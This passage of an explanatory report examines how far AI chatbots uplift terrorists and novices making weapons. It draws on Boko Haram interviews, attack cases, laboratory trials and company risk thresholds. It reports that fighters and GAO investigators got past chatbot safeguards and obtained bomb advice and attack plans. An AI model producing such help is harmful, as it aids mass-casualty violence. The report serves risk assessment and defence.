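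| Planning attacks with smaller units | A staff officer's experience | Fighters and weapons |
| Crossing defensive trenches on motorcycles | An instructor's coaching | Motorcycles, riders and practice |
| Reviewing attacks | A senior commander's judgement | Survivors who could report what happened |

Every use in the table replaced or added to expertise, and none replaced missing materials. Explosives come closest to an exception, because former members said that AI had advised them on what to put into their bombs. But the advice was useful only because the group could get those ingredients and already had people who built bombs. The former members described a bigger explosion, not a bomb that needed fewer or more easily available materials. The same kind of advice would directly weaken the controls if it helped a group switch materials after a supply cut, but the interviewees described no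 such case.

AI may also affect supply indirectly. According to ASIS International, the study argues that improvements reinforce one another. For example, better recruitment can bring in people with aviation knowledge, who then make it easier to buy drone components, although somebody still has to sell the parts. In Mali, DW reports, researchers believe that JNIM has used AI to help modify its drones. This too would be advice about aircraft the group already had.

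The advice may have saved manpower. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and later learned with AI's help that 20 could sometimes be enough. If that is accurate, the group could carry out more attacks with the same number of fighters, or lose fewer in each one. But its commanders might have learned the same thing from their losses without AI.

Fighters who had seen motorcycles jump over gaps in a film asked AI how to do it, then practised until they could jump the army's trenches in an attack. The chatbot could help them find a method faster, but the riders had to practise to gain the tacit knowledge it required.

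The advice mainly helped with the knowledge stage, though it also affected production and delivery. Dominican Republic Post reported that bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot whenever they had a problem. They were getting information during the physical work, which makes the division between planning and physical work in CSET's diagram less clear. A bomb-maker who gets a useful answer may waste less material and produce more working weapons. But the advice does not supply the materials, and ISWAP's workshops on Lake Chad still need commercial or captured drones to fit explosives to.

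### How far to trust the accounts

Direct testimony from inside an armed group is rare, and 27 people from two rival factions is a large sample for this kind of research. Their accounts agree on several points that would be hard to invent independently, such as the special units and the foreign trainers. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported his own early findings. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), considers such testimony imperfect alone but potentially very valuable when analysts combine it with intelligence reports and companies' data.

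The weaknesses mostly concern the size of the effect. The interviewees were remembering events from a year or more earlier, and some were enthusiastic about the technology. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that the group had received an answer on everything, but this does not show how many of the answers were right. In its passage on bomb-making, Dominican Republic Post reports that roughly 10 of the 27 interviewees discussed the use of AI, so the claims about stronger explosives probably rest on ten people or fewer.

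Another former fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But the interviews could not include anyone who died after following a wrong answer from AI, and former members are more likely to remember advice that worked.

The study has no comparison group and does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities. As HSToday points out, it also does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. During the same years, ISWAP also received money, technical guidance and human trainers from the Islamic State, any of which could have led to more powerful bombs or better-planned attacks.

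One passage quoted by ASIS International describes coordinated drone attacks at several sites that would have been "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which ISWAP's first recorded attack with armed drones targeted only one base and came in December 2024, at the end of the period that most interviewees could describe. The passage may also refer to reconnaissance flights or to attacks that nobody outside the group recorded. But it attributes the attacks to a combination of improvements, so it does not show how much the chatbots contributed.

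The totals for attacks and deaths also do not show how much the AI training contributed. According to the Institute for Security Studies article *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, ISWAP carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people in an offensive that began in early 2025. The offensive followed the AI training, but it also followed the arrival of armed drones and drone trainers. The insurgency was already very deadly before then, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s. Comparing areas or units that received AI training at different times would be more informative.

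The Institute for Security Studies, which also interviewed former fighters, could not confirm broader use of AI in ISWAP's operations. Juelich's interviewees could still be right. If only commanders and a few specialists could use the chatbots, most former fighters would never have seen one, and another researcher could easily interview nobody who had.

Before the Cambridge study, an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging, "with little sophistication". That now seems to understate how organised the use was in the two Boko Haram factions, though it is still unknown how much more dangerous AI made them.

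### Lower barriers and viable plans

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian expect AI to lower barriers without transforming terrorism overnight. They argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a new kind of bomb that fails wastes scarce resources and may expose its makers, while older methods remain effective. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect that less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent, but that there will be few highly sophisticated attacks.

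*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, similarly finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves operational capability, though it accepts that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible. Juelich's interviews add much better evidence of AI use, but they don't measure its effect on capability, so they don't overturn the article's conclusion.

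Boko Haram's use of AI counts against one part of the CSIS argument. Byman and Subrahmanian think that factional divisions, scarce resources and fear of infiltration discourage groups from experimenting. Boko Haram has all three problems, yet both factions adopted AI and trained people to use it, probably because a group loses almost nothing by asking a chatbot a question, compared with what it loses when a bomb fails. Groups that are cautious about new weapons may still try new sources of advice about familiar ones. Juelich's interviewees described conventional uses, although some interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons.

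Byman also edited Juelich's December 2026 article, and the introduction under his name says Boko Haram used AI to become deadlier. Former members say this, but the study did not measure whether AI had that effect.

Small improvements can matter a great deal to a group that already has weapons and attacks often, as Byman and Subrahmanian also argue. The small cell in the earlier example has chances of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5 of getting through knowledge, production and delivery. If AI advice raises its knowledge figure by half, to 0.3, its overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. For an insurgent group with chances of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the same proportional increase would raise the knowledge figure to 0.9 and the overall chance from about 43% to 65%. Over 100 attempts, the cell would gain an average of 0.25 successes, while the insurgents would gain almost 22.

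These invented numbers illustrate why the same advice can be much more useful to a group with workshops and fighters. The insurgents have largely solved the production problems that still stop the cell, so additional knowledge leads to successful attacks.

In spring 2026, GAO, the congressional auditing office, covertly tested what chatbots could offer someone starting with only an idea. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. Investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. Two produced information for vehicle bombs meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans included specific targets, locations, timing and methods, and each took less than 12 hours to produce.

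GAO attributes the danger to speed, because the platforms could assemble existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This saves time at the knowledge stage. To measure it as uplift, investigators would need a second team planning the same attacks without AI, a kind of comparison researchers have used in laboratory trials. Both Juelich's interviewees and GAO's investigators got past the platforms' safeguards, though the companies say they have strengthened these since 2024.

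GAO judged the plans viable after doing research, watching locations and interviewing experts. Such checks can confirm a target's location and that the method could work, but not that a particular person would get the materials without attracting attention, build a working device and go through with the attack. Byman and Subrahmanian note that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics. The Parsons Green bomber, for instance, reached the target, but the device only partly exploded.

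GAO's four cases also differ in how much work remains once an attacker has a plan. A vehicle bomber has to produce the bomb, while a shooter can buy a finished weapon, at least in much of the United States. An expert might call both plans viable, but the shooter has less to get wrong. Manufacturing barriers give the least protection against firearms attacks, so help with choosing a target or timing could matter more in those attacks.

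### Cases in police and court records

The researchers Webber and Broekaert found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Some increase was likely anyway, because chatbots were becoming common among the general public. A plotter who used a chatbot may have gained very little from it. Police and court records sometimes include more detail about what the AI contributed.

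On 1 January 2025 a serving American soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives, among other things. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. The soldier was in the special forces, so he had some training, and he had little difficulty with supplies because he filled the vehicle with commercially available goods. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot changed the outcome.

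In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. A federal complaint against an alleged accomplice said that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives and that the accomplice had shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosives ingredient. If the complaint is accurate, AI supplied some of the knowledge the bomber needed, but he still depended on another person for material.

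An explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 killed more than a dozen people. CSIS reports that India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026, alleging that the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes the suspects as a cell aligned with al-Qaeda. This allegation does not separate ChatGPT's contribution from YouTube's. The explosion also came from a car, so if the research concerned a rocket, as the charge sheet's wording suggests, it may have contributed nothing to the weapon used.

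## Trials of whether AI helps novices do physical work, 2024 to 2026

Nobody knows what the plotters in these court cases, or Juelich's former fighters, would have managed without a chatbot. Researchers can compare work with and without AI in a randomised trial, where they assign volunteers by chance to one or the other, give both groups the same task and count how many succeed.

Trials of whether AI helps novices are easier to run in biology than in bomb-making, because dangerous and harmless biological work share many basic techniques. Volunteers can grow ordinary cells or make a harmless virus, and instruments can show whether they succeeded. No ethics board would approve a trial in which volunteers built bombs. AI companies also had a reason to fund biology trials, since biological misuse is one of the risks that worry them most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund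 the largest trial.

Biology therefore offers the best controlled evidence on the gap between knowing how to make something and making it. The gap may be smaller for weapons such as the IRA's mortars, because their failures are easier to notice than failures in biology.

The early studies tested only planning. In 2024 RAND asked small teams to plan biological attacks with or without AI, and OpenAI gave a written exercise to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. The models in both are long out of date, and a good written plan is weak evidence that the person who wrote it could carry it out.

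### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In summer 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. (LLMs, large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A computer program assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

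Three "core" tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task and a measuring task. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment.

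Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the rates for each task.

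| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap at this task was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. AI probably did help somewhat, although comparing two groups in many ways will produce a few differences by chance.

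Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). A statistical model gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These figures cover any benefit, however small, and someone who gets one step further before failing still hasn't produced a virus.

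Active Site gave all 153 participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to work in secret. Even without a supply barrier, 144 of them failed to complete the core tasks. Skill and time limited these novices more than supply did, which agrees with the older evidence on tacit knowledge from Aum and the state weapons programmes. However, 156 hours is a short time to learn laboratory work, and a determined attacker could spend years learning it.

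### Four people against five

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished, which is too few to settle much. If one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have led by 6.5% to 5.3%, and news reports might have said that AI helps novices make viruses.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, that covers success rates with AI from 1.6% (about 1 person in 77) to 17% (about 13 in 77). The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI made novices much worse at the whole set of tasks, or that it more than doubled their success rate.

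The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected, a rise in the success rate from about 19% without AI to 40% with it. But few people in either group succeeded, so Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

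After seeing how low the completion rates were, the researchers fitted one model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect unlikely, but a multiplier of 2.6 would still matter for security. Applied to the production stage in the earlier example of a small cell, it would raise the chance of a successful attack from one in 200 to about one in 76.

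The AI group did better on most tasks but worse on the main result, largely because of DNA assembly, the one task in which it trailed. About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, compared with about nine in the internet group. But only four of those 14 had also completed the DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine.

Nine people finished all the core tasks, but only two or three would have if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others. That estimate comes from multiplying the rates in the table, which gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group. One reason for the difference is that only people who had grown cells successfully could attempt the virus task. Another is probably that the same able or persistent people did well at several tasks, and simply multiplying the rates doesn't account for that.

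A smaller trial gave a more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who had never done this kind of laboratory work. They had to make common laboratory bacteria produce a human protein, which takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

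The pilot's other figures are less reliable. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The published total for the internet group is three of five, but the text describes only one extra success, which would make two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the pilot didn't test what novices could do alone.

The trial's observations are more useful than its totals. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could process images and produce speech, the instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also complained that the later text-only answers were too long and slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials record where and why people fail, because they doubt that such trials can be large enough for firm statistics.

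### The same novices at a keyboard

AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task takes place on a computer, or "in silico". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale AI, ran the study with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities. Novices with AI consistently did better than those with only the internet, and on several sets they did better than trained experts.

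The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were also available to Active Site's participants, so better AI can't explain the difference between the two studies. Participants in the computer study were finished once they had a correct answer, while those in the laboratory had to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and then carry it out by hand, many times in a row.

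*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the computer study, argues that the study's headline figure is less impressive than it sounds. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the rates were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. The post adds that results were least certain for the task most relevant to misuse. The low scores are a fair reason not to call these novices competent, but they also reflect hard questions, since the same novices beat experts on some of the question sets.

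Novices also got less from the models than they could have. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Active Site's participants may also have underused the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although sending one is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

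In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. This is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is still a large gain.

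The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no results for a group without AI, so these findings don't show how much AI helped. The heavier users may already have been keener or more capable. In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells.

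A trial of computer attacks suggests that manual skill is only part of the problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared people at several skill levels, with and without AI. There was little sign that AI helped them complete a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. The attacks involved no physical work, so people with AI help may fail at long chains of steps even when they only have to type. If so, some of the failure in Active Site's laboratory had little to do with tacit knowledge.

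### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
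|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successful people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the types of forecaster could be partly luck.

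The result changed forecasters' estimates of the danger less than one might expect. Before it, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and the median had fallen to 0.2%. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

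These forecasters evidently thought that novices' skill was only one of several factors in the risk. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and an accident in a professional laboratory doesn't depend on what a novice can do with a chatbot. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they raised their median estimate of the risk to 0.7%, roughly doubling it.

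The forecasters also predicted the results of a repeat trial. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. A 7% rate would mean one or two more people succeeding than in 2025. The forecasters had overestimated AI once and may have overcorrected, because evidence since found in the trial's records gives a reason to expect a larger improvement.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

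In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working for SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to study why DNA assembly had held the AI group back. They found that people had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the physical work, which is purely a thinking problem. Many people had instead taken the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices.

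By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Twelve of the 56 succeeded. Many of the other 44 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those, so fewer people failed at the bench than it first appeared. By the new count, only 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

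The AI models had often given bad advice on this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had received correct advice, followed it and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That is twice as many as did, but the other 35 would still have failed.

That estimate is probably too high, because people who worked out the right choice in 2025 may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis also gives no matching figure for the internet group, which had to make the same choice without AI and did slightly better overall. Still, the estimate changes how to interpret the trial, because better software can correct wrong advice within a year, whereas a lack of practice takes longer to fix.

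Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has written about takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest forms of misuse would not require it.

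Active Site's results support the first part of this argument. More than half the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The second part is harder to test, and the failure of Aum's university-trained biologists gives some reason to doubt it. Jia and colleagues also point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities award in a year, but students have teachers, working equipment and classmates to ask.

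### Working alone with 2025 models

Critics have objected that the trial's conditions were unrealistic. Participants couldn't post questions on forums, send emails or study at home. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study, which is a weaker motive than an attacker would have. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

Outside help was restricted because, if both groups could have consulted a biologist, nobody could have told how much of their success came from AI. A future trial could still isolate AI's contribution by letting both groups use every realistic source of help and giving only one of them AI.

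Other conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory, keep their work secret or handle anything dangerous. They also did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

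A more serious problem for any trial of this kind is that the models it tests become outdated. Four new leading models came out during this trial's eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months later. METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker computer tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, much of it in fixed costs, and the author thinks capable staff are harder to find than money. The 2025 results would still be useful as models change, because they show how novices do without AI, which people could previously only guess.

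As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of people using 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, and they are relevant to the troubleshooting that novices need. But the 2025 models also did well on biology tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models that Active Site's participants used, outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

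### Novices or experts

Another objection is that the trial should have tested experts instead of novices. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. Trials of novices would then reveal the danger too late. The record of actual attackers also supports this objection, since it includes experts such as Aum's chief chemist and the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

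The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to cause a mass-casualty outbreak, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2 on average. For the experts to add as much risk as everyone else, each expert who tried would need to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This would be the case if experts had a 15% chance and novices had one in 10,000.

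Whether AI's help to novices matters more than its help to experts depends on how close to zero a novice's chance of success is. If novices almost never complete the whole project, even multiplying their chance many times adds few successes, and experts matter more. Once some novices begin to succeed, novices matter more because there are so many of them. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives the same result for long and short chains of steps. Many people fall between the two groups, such as biology graduates with some laboratory practice who lack one particular skill. They could gain the most from a good adviser, but no published laboratory trial seems to have tested them.

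Evidence about experts comes mostly from written exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' average accuracy gain was more than three times the students', but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's trial of computer attacks found limited evidence that novices benefit more than skilled people.

METR's author expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define, but wants researchers to start piloting them now. One biologist may have three years of practice and another 20, so two small groups could easily differ by chance. Researchers could avoid this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results.

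Automated laboratories could make a user's hands-on skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI programs turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the machines that carry it out. The system's builders have already supplied some of the skill the user would otherwise need, but people still had to set up the laboratory, prepare and restock materials, and step in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the work involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for anything dangerous.

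## How uplift assessments treat production and supply, 2025 to 2026

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide decisions about whether to release a model, so companies rely mostly on quicker tests, such as exam questions, written plans and long conversations between experts and the model. They compare the results with a threshold, a description of how much help from the model would call for stronger safeguards. Usually the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

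### The actor behind each threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. The second covers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace a type of specialist for such a team, where there may be only a few hundred of these specialists in the world.

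OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. In the 2025 edition, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process through connected equipment without human help. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines the actor by resources, from low to medium, rather than by education.

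*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of such frameworks in editions from 2023 to 2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The table combines that comparison with Anthropic's 2026 policy.

| Threshold | Actor | Stages named | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
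| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and use | No date given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design, testing, formulation and release | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Five, from the idea to release | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resources | Development, preparation and execution | The same work without the model |
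| Amazon | Non-experts | Production and use | Other public research and tools |

All of these thresholds cover physical stages, but the companies mainly use written tests to check whether models meet them. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have included multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. These questions can cover only what someone has managed to write down, which excludes the hardest part of tacit knowledge.

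Only Amazon's framework requires that a model help people produce and use a weapon *reliably*. A model can therefore cross another company's threshold even if most people it helps would still fail. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not rely on physical difficulty when they were unsure. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds, and OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision two months later. Google DeepMind, in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, judged that the model had not reached the threshold because its answers were generally not complete or detailed enough. A better model could therefore reach the threshold even if the laboratory work were no easier.

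The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model came close to the critical level for computer attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework on 1 September.

The baselines also diverge over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes significant uplift as capabilities an attacker "could not find anywhere else". By that standard, the uplift from a company's model shrinks whenever a competitor releases an equally capable one, even though the public is no safer. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how much difference one more model makes.

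### Months of work as a chance to intervene

Anthropic uses the difficulty of production mainly to argue that its safeguards work. In its February 2026 risk report, the company reasoned that making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would need dozens of answers over a long period. Someone who got past the safeguards only once or briefly would therefore gain little. Anthropic admitted it could not be confident about this, because a person might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

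The field and laboratory evidence mostly supports Anthropic's assumption. Boko Haram's bomb-makers reportedly went back to the chatbot whenever they had a problem, and Active Site's novices had weeks of failures to diagnose. But if models give fewer wrong answers, people will need fewer follow-up questions, giving safeguards fewer chances to stop them.

The argument also requires the safeguards to be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Part of the protection the February report relied on was therefore missing when Anthropic published that report, though this doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

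For known weapons, Anthropic has largely stopped treating physical barriers as a reason to release a model without special protection. In February it said its strongest models might meet the first threshold, and in June it treated its new model, Mythos 5, as having met it. Fable, the version for the general public, is the same model with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those safeguards make general release possible.

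### Rare experts and new weapons

Anthropic's second threshold treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to new weapons, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does in her history of state programmes. The scenario assumes that money and equipment are already available, so restricting supply would not affect the result. The February report described each step as plausible but the whole sequence as highly unlikely, since someone would have to fund such a project, succeed and then release the weapon.

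In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two judgements are compatible because a model can help significantly without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had revised the threshold in late May, which makes the June decision harder to compare with earlier ones.

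The tests behind these decisions measure written work by experts. In one trial reported in February, biologists with PhD-level training used Claude to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the danger it was testing for.

Later models save experts a lot of time without making their ideas much more workable. The November system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes expert teams working for 16 hours on harmless stand-in problems, such as viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, roughly seven times as long. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which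 details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that this method would detect when a model does cross it. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends new tests, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments. Both criticisms seem fair. Without a stated score, the company can decide what a result means after seeing it.

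### Amazon's test across the stages of an attack

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to set such criteria in advance. The group includes Gary Ackerman, who wrote the study of the IRA's mortars. Their framework, published in July 2026, requires researchers to decide who takes part, which stages the participants plan and how large an improvement must be to count.

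The researchers tested an unreleased model and collected 527 usable entries from participants with little scientific training. Each participant planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second, so the researchers could measure the model's help in writing a plan separately from its help in improving one.

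Experts then scored stages such as acquisition, production and delivery separately, without knowing which plans had involved AI. For each stage, they assumed that all the earlier ones had succeeded. The multiplying model of an attack requires these conditional judgements, which can also show which stage remains weakest.

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field and found the least cause for concern in biology. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

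Requiring a model to improve both new and revised plans reduces false alarms, but a real attacker might need only one kind of help. In at least one field, the model improved one kind of plan and worsened the other. A group that already had a poor plan could benefit from a model that was cleared under this rule.

Another criterion in the framework is whether the plans are likely enough to succeed, judged against past plots. The last column below gives the lower of two average estimates, one from technical experts and one from experts in terrorism and security.

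| Field | Past plots counted | Cut-off: share in which attackers used the agent | Estimated chance of delivery, plans made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 55% | 11% |
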